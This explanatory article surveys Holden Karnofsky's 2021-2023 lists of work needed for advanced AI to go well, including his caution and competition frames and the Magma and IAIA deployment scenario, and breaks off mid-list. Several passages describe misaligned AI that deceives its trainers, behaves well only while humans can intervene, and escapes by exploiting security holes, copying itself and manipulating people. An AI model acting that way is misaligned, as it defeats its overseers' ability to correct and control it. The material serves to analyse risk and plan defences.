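# Holden Karnofsky's lists of what must go right with advanced AI, beyond alignment research

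## The series, its author and the two problems it describes

Between 2021 and 2023 Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropist who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published several lists of what would have to go right for the arrival of very powerful artificial intelligence to end well. Nearly all of them include alignment research, the technical work of getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. The lists also include quite different kinds of work, such as protecting AI systems from theft, measuring how dangerous they are, setting standards for the companies that build them and deciding when to release them. Open Philanthropy had funded work on AI safety since 2015, so Karnofsky could help fund the work he listed.

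### Karnofsky's career and his ties to AI companies

Karnofsky worked in a more familiar kind of charity before he turned to AI. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says looked for the charities that "most cost-effectively helped save lives". It typically focused on programmes such as malaria nets and deworming pills. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. GiveWell (2017) dates Open Philanthropy's independence to June 2017. Karnofsky was its co-CEO when he appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, and he left that post in 2023 to work directly on AI risk. The organisation changed its name to Coefficient Giving (2025) on 18 November 2025, but it was called Open Philanthropy during the years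 of the lists.

The *About (+highlights)* page of his blog, Cold Takes, lists his next position as visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. By July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, he had joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Spencer Greenberg's podcast episode *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* describes his job there as designing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic intends to have as its models become more capable. The job is closely related to his 2022 writing about what a careful AI company might do.

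His ties to the industry are older than that job. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, and his June 2023 list notes that she owns significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He edited one of his posts to add both holdings, explaining that he had expected readers to assume the Anthropic one and that he should have included the OpenAI one before. Open Philanthropy had also made a $30 million grant to OpenAI. In the acknowledgements to the summary of his 2021 series, Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky also names Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother and Anthropic's chief executive, as one of the three people who were the nearest source of much of his thinking.

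Karnofsky has called the conflict of interest significant and does not expect it to go away. He has said that he would pause AI development worldwide if the decision were his, and that almost everything he advocates would lower the value of the equity if it had any effect. That is a fair defence of his advice on standards and security, which take companies time and money. It is a much weaker defence of one entry on the June 2023 list, helping a careful AI company succeed, under which he placed his disclosure.

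### The argument of the 2021 series

The lists rest on an argument that Karnofsky made in 2021 in "The Most Important Century", a series of posts on Cold Takes. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said he wrote the series because Open Philanthropy was making very large decisions about money and talent based on a belief that nobody had written down in one place. Its researchers had produced technical reports on parts of the question, and the posts combined their findings for people who would never read the reports.

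The argument begins with PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), Karnofsky's name for AI that can automate all the human work that advances science and technology. PASTA is one possible form of transformative AI, a broader term for AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Karnofsky uses economic history to show why automated research would matter so much. For most of history, more food meant more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food. In his example, eight people start with eight units of food and have eight ideas, each of which raises the food supply by half. That gives them about 205 units (8 × 1.5⁸), enough for 205 people with 205 ideas of their own. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago because societies stopped turning extra resources into extra people and simply became richer. AI researchers would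 restore it, since more resources would mean more AIs, whose ideas would produce more resources.

According to the summary, if standard models of growth include full automation of innovation, productivity goes to infinity within the century, which is impossible in a real economy. Karnofsky points out that even today's rate of growth could not last another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not hold enough atoms. But his argument only requires progress to speed up enormously. According to the guide to his AI posts on Cold Takes, the most central point of the series is that the distant future could come much sooner than people tend to imagine.

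In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, the September 2021 Cold Takes post that contains the first of the lists, Karnofsky estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. The basis for these figures included a survey of AI researchers and a comparison between the computing power needed to train AI models and the computing that human brains do. He admitted that AI forecasting was not yet an established field and had no expert consensus like the one on climate change.

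Rapid progress would also bring forward decisions that might otherwise be thousands of years away. Karnofsky's chief example is "digital people", simulated people who run as software, could be copied or sped up, and need not age or die. A society of such people could be far more stable than any in history, and whoever set it up might fix its character permanently. In his introduction to the series, *The Most Important Century*, he imagined stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years, and he thought it very unclear whether this would be good. He considered it important that many outcomes were possible and that people alive now might affect which one came about.

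People might also lose the power to decide if AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In Cold Takes' *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* (January 2023), Karnofsky traced the danger to how companies train their systems. They use a long process of trial and error, rewarding the system for results that people judge to be good. When people reward a false answer because they believe it, they unintentionally train the system to deceive them. Punishing bad behaviour may not cure it either, since the system could learn to behave well only while humans are able to intervene. A takeover would not require AI far cleverer than any person. If businesses put AI systems of roughly human ability to work throughout the economy, the systems could come to outnumber people and command more resources. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky said that if humanity stays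 as reckless as he thinks it is, the odds of things going well are roughly even.

*The wild and wacky claims of Karnofsky's Most Important Century*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Karnofsky for a lack of rigour and for claims so vague that they seem to shift. The criticism is strongest against his claims about the galaxy, which nobody can test, but his lists hardly depend on those. For his December 2022 list he assumed three things: that something like PASTA could arrive this century, that it might well be misaligned unless developers took special care, and that it could be hard to tell whether it was. A reader can accept all three without accepting his claims about digital people.

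### The alignment problem and the deployment problem

Karnofsky's September 2022 post *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* describes two problems. The alignment problem is the technical problem of how to build powerful AI that behaves as intended. The deployment problem is the strategic problem of how and when to build and release powerful AI while its safety is uncertain and rivals may be close to releasing their own.

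Suppose that one company has solved the alignment problem for its own AI. The AI can do the work of the company's scientists, and the company has good reason to trust it. A rival a few months behind has a similar AI, has done little to make it safe and plans to release it anyway. Solving alignment for its own AI does not make the rival's any safer, so the first company still needs an answer to the deployment problem. It could share its safety methods, propose a deal, ask a government to step in, or use its own AI to find and repair the security holes that a dangerous AI could exploit.

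Karnofsky imagined that alignment turned out to be fairly easy, with a safe system taking only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one. He still found this nerve-racking, because many developers might try to build such systems and some would not make the extra effort. Conversely, if every rival agreed to wait, someone would still have to use the time to learn how to build such a system safely.

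Solving the alignment problem, in this sense, would not prevent misuse, because an aligned AI does what its user intends and the user may intend something terrible. In the September 2022 post, human misuse becomes a main danger only once the risk of misaligned AI is very low. This helps explain why misuse gets less space than misalignment on most of the lists.

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) describes two risks that a company must weigh when it is unsure of its own AI. Action risk is the risk that the company's AI causes a catastrophe, and inaction risk is the risk that a less careful party's AI does so while the company holds back. In theory, the company should release its AI when the inaction risk is larger. But as Karnofsky conceded elsewhere, the company cannot measure either risk with any confidence, and it will be tempted to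 believe that its own AI is safer than other people's.

Karnofsky (2022) titled his December 2022 list *Racing through a minefield* after his image of the predicament, in which developers cause a catastrophe if they go too fast and let someone less cautious get ahead if they go too slowly. He called companies and governments cautious actors if they take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, and incautious actors if they do not. The prospect of explosive progress makes racing more tempting, because if AI can pack hundreds of years of advances into a few months, a developer with a lead of a few months could end up with technology effectively centuries ahead.

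Most entries in the lists are levers, kinds of action that could improve the odds of a good outcome. Threat assessment means measuring how dangerous AI systems are and demonstrating it to others. Standards and monitoring means agreed tests and required precautions for dangerous AI, with checks that developers comply. Selective information sharing means that a developer publishes what reduces risk, restricts what would help incautious actors and guards the rest. Model weights, the numbers that training produces, need guarding most, because anyone who copies them has in effect copied the AI. Defensive deployment means holding an AI back until it is safe enough and then releasing it promptly, so that it helps protect against more dangerous systems.

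### From a call to vigilance to the lists

The 2021 series contained little about any of these levers. Karnofsky (2021) ended it on 14 September with *Call to vigilance*, which he wrote in place of the usual call to action. In it, he asked readers to take whatever robustly good actions they could and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act later.

He explained in the introduction to a later set of posts, *AI Strategy Nearcasting*, that he had held back because many actions that would help under one theory of how events will unfold would do harm under another. For example, someone who mainly fears carelessness wants AI development to slow down, while someone who mainly fears that the wrong country will develop advanced AI first may want it to speed up. Without a way to choose between such theories, he could list only the few actions that looked good under all of them.

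Karnofsky began a second series in 2022. In its introduction, *Implications of The Most Important Century*, he acknowledged that the first series had said relatively little about what people could do, and he promised to be much more specific about what was likely to happen and what actions would help. Misaligned AI would be a key focus, partly because many readers still found the idea comical.

The specialist posts that Karnofsky wrote alongside the series relied on what he called the nearcast, strategic analysis that assumes transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. This assumption lets the analyst discuss familiar kinds of companies and governments instead of guessing at those of 2060, but advice fitted to the world of 2022 becomes outdated as that world changes.

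The lists came out over 21 months. After the ones already mentioned, Karnofsky published *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* in February 2023. In June he published *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023) for readers who kept asking him what the plan was.

| Date | List | Audience | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Actions that help under most assumptions | General readers | Four, plus "Donating?" with a question mark |
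| September 2022 | Priorities for an imagined AI company and a monitoring agency | Specialists on the AI Alignment Forum | No fixed number; four main priorities for the company in the first of three phases |
| 22 December 2022 | Levers for cautious actors | General readers, with advice for companies and governments | Six |
| January 2023 | Issues that transformative AI could raise for society | General readers | Six |
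| February 2023 | Measures for AI companies | Staff of major AI companies and interested outsiders | Four headings, the first of which covers alignment research, security and safety standards |
| 6 June 2023 | Interventions against misaligned AI | People already worried about AI catastrophe, including those who thought most interventions hopeless | Four |

The numbers in the last column do not measure the same thing. The January 2023 entries are issues, such as imbalances of power between countries, and for several of them Karnofsky did not feel able to recommend any action. In the other lists, he grouped the same work differently each time. Information security was part of selective information sharing in December 2022, shared a heading with alignment research in February 2023, and had its own entry in June 2023.

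## 2021: caution, competition and the first list of helpful actions

Karnofsky published his first list in September 2021, at the end of a post about why people who expected AI to transform the world often gave opposite advice about what to do. He traced their advice to two ways of seeing the problem, the "caution" frame and the "competition" frame. Actions that look important in one frame often look harmful in the other, so he listed only actions that seemed helpful in both.

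### Two views of what could go wrong

People who take the caution frame worry about how the world gets to transformative AI, especially that developers will be hasty or reckless. In the post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky ranked four ways the transition could go. The worst is misaligned AI, which could sideline or kill humanity. He called the second worst "Adversarial Technological Maturity", in which people keep control of their AI but use it against each other. Once digital people or AIs can copy themselves without limit, a country gains influence by multiplying them faster than its rivals. Countries might go to war early to stop a rival from making its rule permanent, and a single totalitarian regime could end up ruling large parts of the galaxy.

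A negotiated settlement would be better than either. For example, it might let each country create a certain number of digital people within a limited region of space. The best outcome would be to delay every irreversible step while people worked out together what future they wanted, a period the philosopher Toby Ord calls the "Long Reflection". Karnofsky did not treat this ranking as absolute, because a struggle between countries could turn out worse than misaligned AI if it gave power to people who deliberately inflict suffering.

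On this ranking, gaining time and building trust matter a great deal. A supporter of caution might try to improve relations between the major powers, perhaps with an AI version of Pugwash, an international conference that aims to reduce the risk of military conflict. They might also discourage governments and investors from spending heavily on AI research, and urge AI companies to consider the consequences of their work before publishing it or scaling it up.

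People who take the competition frame care more about who makes the decisions. If one country develops PASTA first, its government could decide whether and how to regulate an explosion of new technologies, and the people running the leading company could have a lot of influence too. Someone who takes this frame might therefore push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up a company whose leaders seem likely to make wise choices.

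Suppose the United States could greatly increase its spending on AI to build PASTA before China does. A supporter of competition would welcome the money because it would make an authoritarian government less likely to preside over the transition. A supporter of caution would object that it leaves less time for alignment research and gives China a reason to hurry too. If the United States held back for two years instead, alignment researchers would gain two years, but so would China's AI developers. The two supporters could agree about these effects and still disagree about what to do. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, which he gave while he was still writing the post, Karnofsky said that the argument for the United States getting there first might be right, but that racing could also be exactly how people lose control of the whole process.

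Caution and competition can overlap. Karnofsky pointed out that someone might want to move fast now in the hope of giving one country a clear enough lead that it could later slow down and make its AI safe.

### The case for competition and Karnofsky's doubts

The case for competition is strongest for someone who thinks alignment will be easy, or that the idea of misaligned AI is confused. On that view, powerful AI will do what its owners want, so what matters most is who owns it. If an authoritarian government could use AI to make its rule permanent, a democracy that slowed down to avoid an imaginary danger would risk letting that happen.

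A lead could also matter to people who do fear misalignment, as Karnofsky argued in the 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He called an American lead in AI a legitimate goal, partly because he favours democratic government. He also thought that the United States probably had a higher density of AI workers concerned about safety, and that a country with a big lead might find it easier to get an agreement not to race, because when two countries are closely matched, either could win by breaking the agreement. He did not want the United States to use its lead to crush everyone else.

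A lead helps with safety only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down and take precautions, and trying to gain a lead may not work. If China responds to American spending by spending more itself, both countries develop advanced AI sooner and neither gains on the other.

In 2021 Karnofsky expected people to overrate competition by default. He thought they get more excited about helping the good guys win than about avoiding an impersonal failure that hurts everybody, and that they are too confident about who the good guys are. He also saw speeding up a favoured country or company as more lucrative and exciting than restraint. It is much easier to fear falling behind a threatening rival than to fear spoiling the galaxy's long-run future through haste. Concern about misaligned AI is at a further disadvantage because it reminds people of *The Terminator*.

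Most of these are reasons to expect people to favour competition whether or not it is right. They do not show that it is wrong, since an exciting and lucrative strategy can still be the best one available. His point about the good guys is a stronger objection, because the competition frame does not help someone who cannot tell which government would use AI well. When Karnofsky asked which governments were least likely to use AI to entrench one group's power, he could not name any that he felt great about. Even so, he put serious weight on both frames and remained quite uncertain which was more helpful.

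### Why the choice depends on how hard alignment is

Karnofsky thought the choice between the caution and competition frames depended heavily on how hard the alignment problem turns out to be. In a hypothetical case, the outcome is good only if the AI is aligned and the better of two governments has it first. Racing makes it more likely that the better government gets there first, but less likely that its AI is aligned.

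| Difficulty of alignment | Strategy | Chance that the AI is aligned | Chance that the better government is first | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Go slowly | 99% | 50% | About 50% |
| Easy | Race | 98% | 70% | About 69% |
| Hard | Go slowly | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Hard | Race | 10% | 70% | 7% |

Racing is the better strategy if alignment is easy, but much the worse one if alignment is hard. The calculation assumes that aligned AI controlled by the other government has no value, which favors racing.

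Nobody knew which pair of rows was closer to the truth. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5%, others put it above 95%, and the rest gave almost every answer in between. This supports his claim that even the people who had thought most about the matter had reached practically no consensus. The answers reflect more than the difficulty of the problem, however, because a respondent might think it quite solvable and still expect developers to neglect it.

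He listed several other open questions:

- whether transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years or much later
- whether the leading systems would go from very limited to very capable quickly or gradually
- whether to hope for a major role for government projects or for development mainly by private companies
- whether some governments were more likely than others to use AI carefully and humanely
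- what a government or company should actually do if it gained the power to speed up science dramatically

So much was unsettled that Karnofsky, whose wife had co-founded an AI company, found it very hard to say whether starting one made a good outcome more or less likely.

### Testing the "robustly helpful" actions

Karnofsky still thought that four kinds of work were clearly valuable, the first of which was technical research on alignment. His examples included using human feedback to train AI to summarise text, working out how AI systems reason, and stopping them from making terrible judgements about images designed to fool them. He also included theoretical work on how an AI could be very advanced without being dangerously unpredictable. Supporters of caution want this research because it makes the worst outcome less likely. Supporters of competition have reason to want it too, since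 a country gains little by being first to build an AI it cannot control. The research could also show how hard alignment is, which would help settle the argument between them.

Alignment research can still backfire. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky worried that a promising technique might draw people away from one that would have worked, or wrongly convince them that they had solved the problem. It might also help a malicious group control its AI and seize power. His summarisation example suggests another risk, because an AI that has learned what people like is a better product, and better products attract the investment that supporters of caution want to discourage.

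By 2025 he thought a given AI safety project was barely more likely than not to improve the very long-run future, though he gave better odds to a large increase in all such work. That is a much weaker claim than "robustly helpful". He already had doubts in 2021. Open Philanthropy funded a lot of alignment research, but he admitted in that year's interview that he could not say any of it was making people noticeably safer.

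His next entry was seeking "strategic clarity" through research on the open questions. This is the most plausibly neutral entry, since neither side wants to spend years on the wrong strategy. It could do harm if people acted on an answer too early. A few encouraging results on alignment might seem to justify haste, and a forecast that powerful AI was close might start the race that supporters of caution fear. The research also has to reach decision-makers before they commit themselves.

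Karnofsky also proposed helping governments and societies become "well, nicer". Helping a particular country get ahead in AI could make things better or worse, but he thought that giving it more inclusive values and more thoughtful leaders was good under either frame. The country would use its power better if it won the race, and would presumably be easier to deal with if the world needed an agreement. This is the vaguest entry on the list, and he did not name a policy or an organisation that would bring it about. Changing a society's values may also take longer than developing transformative AI. Reformers would have to decide whose values count as better, which risks the overconfidence about good guys that he had just warned about. They might even make a race more likely, if citizens became prouder of their government and keener for it to win.

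The last of the four was spreading ideas and building communities. Karnofsky wanted more people, especially in AI companies and governments, who expected AI to bring extreme change and thought misalignment was at least plausibly a real concern. He wanted them to seek the best outcome for the whole world rather than try to make sure their home country led in AI research. Such people could act once it became clearer what would help.

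But this entry favors the caution frame. Karnofsky explicitly wanted recruits to take that frame seriously, and he hoped they would avoid an attitude that is a common form of competition. Someone who thinks misalignment is a fantasy would have little reason to fund this work. The work can also backfire, because the idea that AI will be powerful is easier to grasp than the idea that it may be dangerous to whoever builds it. People who take in only the easier idea may rush to build AI first. In Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (January 2023), Karnofsky reported seeing something like this in several significant cases, which he did not identify.

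He added "Donating?" with a question mark because, although he co-led a large funder, he saw no easy way to improve the odds with money. Even $1 trillion sent to the right place, he wrote, would not let everyone stop worrying about alignment. This fits the rest of the list, in which the shortage is of people who understand the problem and know what to do about it. By 2025 he was more positive, and told 80,000 Hours that the case for donating was getting stronger because there was more useful work to fund. He also thought it was becoming a problem for one funder, or a few very large ones, to pay for everything.

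### Vigilance in place of action

Karnofsky ended the series with "Call to Vigilance" instead of a call to action because it was still so unclear what would help and what would do harm. He told readers who accepted his arguments not to rush to "do something" and then move on. He contrasted the mood he wanted with the excitement of someone who has spotted a billion-dollar company. His own reaction to the most important century was closer to nausea and a need to sit down and think.

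To stay vigilant, Karnofsky suggested that readers learn about AI, science and technology, and the relevant areas of policy and national security, and that they move their careers in a more relevant direction when they had the chance. He also encouraged them to meet others with the same interests, and recommended the effective altruism community as the best place to do so. His most immediate offer was a form where readers could describe their skills, so that he and his colleagues could find them when a suitable job came up.

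This was reasonable advice for people who could not tell whether a given action would help or harm, since they could learn more before acting. But waiting has a downside if AI companies do not wait too, especially for supporters of caution, who are short of time. In the 2021 interview, Karnofsky accepted that someone with other exciting work might reasonably tell him to come back in ten years, when he knew what he wanted. He thought it would be a massive mistake for everybody to give that answer. In January 2023 he called his earlier suggestions "pretty lame".

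### What the first list lacked

Of the four main entries, only alignment research is a separate entry on both the December 2022 and June 2023 lists. The 2021 post already included several of the other actions on those later lists, but Karnofsky classed them as disputed. He placed avoiding races and being careful about what to publish under the caution frame, and helping a well-run AI company under the competition frame. He had also begun to think about standards. In the 2021 interview he suggested that the world might forbid or stigmatise building very large AI models until developers could give certain assurances about safety, but he said the idea needed a lot more work.

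His strict test does not explain every omission from the list. Information security is missing, although both sides have good reason to want it. Supporters of caution do not want a reckless group to copy a powerful AI, and supporters of competition do not want a rival government to steal it. Threat assessment appears only as a by-product of alignment research, even though better measurements of the danger would have helped people choose between the frames. The value of both measures is easier to see from the position of a company that already has a dangerous AI and must decide what to do with it. Karnofsky left that decision among his open questions in 2021 and tried to work through it in detail a year later.

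## September 2022: a scenario with one careful company and one monitoring agency

On 21 September 2022 Karnofsky published *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, in which he worked out what a careful AI company should do if it were about a year from building transformative AI. He also imagined an agency that keeps track of dangerous AI projects and tries to stop them. The list he published that December is a shorter version of this post.

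### The nearcast method

Karnofsky had introduced the nearcast, which assumes a world much like today's, on 25 August. He adapted the name from "nowcasting", and his example was FiveThirtyEight's Now-Cast, which estimated who would win an election held that day. That is easier than predicting the result of the actual election.

Karnofsky hoped analysts could start from the nearcast and ask how the real future was likely to differ from it. If transformative AI came soon, people would have little time to react, so plans made in advance would be especially valuable. Analysts could also repeat the exercise as the world changed and learn from how their conclusions shifted, though he admitted that this was not a good way to learn.

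One commenter thought the name "nearcast" claimed too much, because election and weather forecasters have a record of success and can check their forecasts against results, which nobody can do for transformative AI before it arrives. Karnofsky accepted that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. He still thought it worth doing because even a little more clarity would be valuable when so much was at stake. A nearcast can still be useful if its advice applies when the details change.

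Karnofsky expected one important detail of his scenario to be wrong. In it, the world changes fairly little until transformative AI is a year away, then changes radically. He thought the real transition would probably be more gradual, but he found it easier to think about one momentous decision than about a company deciding, for the twentieth time that year, whether to release a slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous system. This simplification makes the company's position look clearer than it may turn out to be, because a company that faces many small decisions may never reach a moment that obviously calls for special measures.

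### Magma and IAIA

The company in the scenario is Magma, a name Karnofsky borrowed from his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Its leaders have good reason to believe they can build something like PASTA within a year. They train their AI by trial and error on a wide range of tasks, and they know too little about its inner workings to see directly what it is aiming at.

Magma can also delay an AI by six months to two years to make it safer, without much risk that a competitor will release something comparable first. This could be because it has more money, more talent or better algorithms than its rivals, or because its closest rivals are just as careful.

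The agency is the International AI Agency (IAIA), which Karnofsky named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to an international body backed by a treaty. It tracks projects that might produce transformative AI and can censure dangerous ones or try to shut them down. A regulator could require companies to accept monitoring, but a nonprofit would need their permission.

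For most of the post, Karnofsky assumed that IAIA's power comes mainly from its reputation. It has attracted excellent staff, and its recommendations are well informed and well argued, so governments follow them by default. Formal powers could also help, for example if the US Congress authorised the president in advance to act on IAIA's recommendations.

### Action risk and inaction risk

Magma has to weigh the risk that its own AI causes a catastrophe (action risk) against the risk that a less careful developer's AI does (inaction risk). Karnofsky thought that internet access might be enough for a misaligned AI to cause one. It could exploit security holes, copy itself until there were about as many copies as people, and manipulate people into helping it.

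In a hypothetical example comparing the two risks, Magma's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if released now, and another year of safety work would cut this to 5%. A rival's AI has a 50% chance of causing one, and the first AI released determines the outcome.

| Chance that the rival releases first if Magma waits | Risk of catastrophe if Magma releases now | Risk of catastrophe if Magma waits a year |
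|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 20% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 27.5% |

Waiting is safer as long as the rival has less than a one-in-three chance of getting there first. Karnofsky gave Magma a lead of up to two years, so it starts the scenario close to the top row and should clearly wait. The decision becomes much harder as that lead shrinks.

Magma has options besides waiting or releasing, so Karnofsky gave it the goal of reducing the chance that less careful developers cause a catastrophe, without causing one itself. He divided this work into three phases, though he expected the boundaries between them to be fuzzy.

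### Phase 1: before there is a safe and transformative AI

In Phase 1, Magma is close to having transformative AI but cannot yet be confident that the AI is aligned. Magma's central task is to get an AI that is both very powerful and safe.

| Task | What Magma does | What IAIA does |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Works on making its AI safe | Finds out which safety measures and tests each company uses, and presses for better ones |
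| Internal security | Protects its model weights from thieves and contains AI that may be misaligned | Presses other companies to protect theirs |
| Deals with rivals | Seeks agreements to collaborate or share information, and possibly mergers | Looks for deals that would benefit both sides |
| Public goods | Produces evidence about the danger and advice on reducing it | Collects lessons from many companies and spreads them |
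| Monitoring | Lets IAIA follow its work | Tracks how close each project is to dangerous AI |

Karnofsky had discussed the alignment methods in an earlier post. They included searching for situations in which the AI misbehaves and training it to behave well in them, and using some AI systems to check others. Outside researchers later tried to estimate Magma's chances of success.

Internal security in this phase is meant to stop a thief from taking the weights and running an unsafe AI elsewhere, and to stop the AI itself from exploiting weaknesses in Magma's computers. Magma would probably need more help from AI to do this as its AI systems improved, so it might have to rely on AI for protection before it fully trusted any.

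The deals are meant to reduce the pressure to race. If a competitor owned shares in Magma, it would benefit from Magma's success and have less reason to try to beat it. Karnofsky thought such deals would become easier once Magma was clearly likely to develop advanced AI first. In 2022, he had the impression that the companies disagreed radically about which of them would matter most. A company that thinks it will win has little reason to accept a junior share in someone else's project.

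The public goods include demonstrations of what AI systems can do, such as exploiting a security hole or manipulating a supervisor. A demonstration could also reassure people if an AI failed to do something dangerous they had expected it to do. Magma could also offer training and briefings.

IAIA can use rewards as well as pressure. Its endorsement might help a company recruit talented staff, and firms that provide computing power might favor companies it endorses. Karnofsky also speculated about computer chips that would let others monitor how a developer was using them, or even shut them down. Rivals could give each other access to these controls, somewhat as countries in the Treaty on Open Skies let each other fly over their territory.

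Magma and IAIA have to be careful about what they share. A list of likely security holes could help even an incautious company protect itself, but the weights of a powerful, misaligned AI would let that company cause a catastrophe with little further effort. Much of what they know is hard to classify as safe or dangerous to share, because research on how to control an AI may also show how to make a more powerful one. Karnofsky suggested sharing such research privately with other cautious companies. He left open how Magma and IAIA would decide which companies were cautious enough, though private sharing among competitors depends heavily on that decision.

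### Phase 2: using safe AI against dangerous AI

Phase 2 begins when Magma has an AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned, while less careful developers could still release AI that isn't aligned. Many people would say that Magma has now solved the alignment problem for its AI. Karnofsky used this description to help readers follow him, but he disliked it because he expected a series of alignment problems rather than one moment when someone solves alignment. He thought a method that works on one AI may fail on a more capable one, and that some AI systems might be very easy to align but too weak to help much.

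Magma's confidence therefore applies only to particular systems and particular uses. Each time it builds a much more powerful AI, it has to establish that the new one is safe.

| Task | What Magma does | What IAIA does |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Uses its safe AI to find better and cheaper methods, and to align more powerful AI | Requires other developers to match the test results that the best methods achieve |
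| Security | Offers products that find and repair security holes | Requires companies and governments to check for holes and repair them |
| Defence through wide use | Offers safe AI for many kinds of work, so that dangerous AI has to compete with it | May limit these products to countries that accept monitoring |
| Detection | Searches the data it can see for signs of misaligned AI | Has AI monitors watch for misaligned AI and perhaps obstruct it |
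| Strategy | Keeps its AI more capable than rivals' and uses it as an adviser | Uses advanced AI to enforce agreements |
| Misuse | Trains its AI to refuse dangerous requests | Sets standards for what AI should refuse |

Ordinary commercial products are important in this phase. If businesses already use safe AI from Magma, the developer of a dangerous AI will find it harder to make money, and so will the AI itself if it escapes. Magma's customers would also get better security without needing to know about misalignment.

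Karnofsky said less about misuse, which he thought people had explored much less than misalignment. An AI might refuse to help someone design weapons to threaten a government, but it should not refuse to help with clean energy just because some of the research could also help with weapons. Its limits could depend on who was asking, just as the weapons a person can buy may depend on a background check. Someone would still have to decide what counted as dangerous, and Karnofsky thought there was a lot of room for debate about who.

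Karnofsky's main hope was that Magma would release powerful, safe AI before more dangerous developers had anything comparable. People would see that it was safe and adopt it widely, which would bring in more resources. Magma would then use this AI to build a more capable one, and the careful developers would stay ahead.

This could fail if alignment methods stopped working as AI became more capable. Magma would then have to slow down to find new ones, while a rival that ignored the problem could keep going. Dangerous developers might also invest more and pull ahead.

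The balance between offence and defence might also be unfavourable, with dangerous AI able to do catastrophic damage even if safe AI had several times its resources. More money and talent could help Magma stay ahead of a rival but would help little here, because a single dangerous release could be enough. Magma and IAIA would have to prevent nearly all such releases.

### Drastic measures

Karnofsky thought IAIA might ask governments to suppress AI development around the world, in either Phase 1 or Phase 2, if it or Magma concluded that nothing else would stop a catastrophic release. He allowed for any means necessary, including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military force. He cited as precedents government action against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and against chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

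The precedents vary. Countries largely stopped making chlorofluorocarbons, for which industry could find substitutes, but several still have nuclear weapons and regard them as essential to their security. A government that expected transformative AI to decide which country dominated the century would probably see it as more like nuclear weapons than chlorofluorocarbons.

Karnofsky saw that warning a government that AI was extremely dangerous could backfire, because the government might decide it should release the most advanced AI it could before its rivals did. He therefore wanted whoever gave the warning to understand the government and preferably to have a strong existing relationship with it.

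Advanced AI might also develop surveillance, weapons or methods of persuasion that helped governments enforce a ban. Magma and IAIA would hopefully use only AI that was very likely to be safe. But Karnofsky could imagine a case in which, as "a true last resort", they should support releasing an AI with a real chance of causing a catastrophe, because other people were about to release something worse.

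He also warned that whoever decides is likely to be biased towards thinking the world is better off if they act first. In the example above, Magma should wait if its rival has a 10% chance of releasing first, and release at once if the chance is 50%. Magma's leaders would prefer the higher estimate if they wanted to win. IAIA could give a second opinion, but only if it was independent of Magma and knew as much about the rival as the company did.

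### Phase 3: when misaligned AI is no longer the main danger

In Phase 3, the risk that anyone in the world will release catastrophically misaligned AI is very low. By then many developers probably have advanced, aligned AI, and the main danger is how people will use it. Some people or governments may try to seize power and keep it permanently.

| Situation | What Magma does | What IAIA does |
|---|---|---|
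| Several groups have a real chance of dominating the world | Helps a group that seems likely to do good, and lobbies it to govern well | Tries to arrange a peaceful agreement, which might divide the world between different governments |
| The world still has many powerful governments that mostly respect one another's borders | Uses its technology to help the better governments and to give people more abilities and choices | Supports the same broad aim, with no separate task in the post |

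Karnofsky wanted people to become more capable and more concerned with the good of everyone, including people in the distant future. For most of the post, he assumed that the same governments would keep ruling the same populations. He thought that improving on this arrangement was up to the world as a whole rather than Magma or its AI, and that a wide range of people could accept such an outcome.

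That restraint is hard to maintain once several groups are trying to dominate the world. If Magma chooses which one to help, a private company is making one of the most important political decisions in history. Karnofsky doubted the competition frame in 2021 because he could not name a government he felt great about, and Magma would face the same difficulty.

### What the scenario implied for 2022

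Karnofsky thought people should arguably have started working towards something like IAIA already. This work would include figuring out how to monitor AI projects around the world and tell whether an AI was dangerous. It would also need people with experience collecting information from several AI companies and turning it into advice that companies and governments would trust.

But he opposed pushing for an actual regulator then, because he thought it was unlikely to help until this preparation was further along. He took the same view of heavy restrictions on the use of AI, which governments might eventually need. He expected a policy change to be much easier if experts had already weighed the arguments and settled the details, and if some of them worked in government or at think tanks.

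There is a good case for this order. A regulator that cannot tell a dangerous AI from a harmless one may require tests that mean little, and companies could cite the results as proof of safety. However, agencies take time to build. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and it came into being in 1957. In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma is within a year of transformative AI and can delay for at most two more years. If AI progress were that fast, waiting for better tests before creating IAIA might mean creating it too late.

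He had more immediate advice for AI companies:

- Build extremely strong information security, and have people try to break it.
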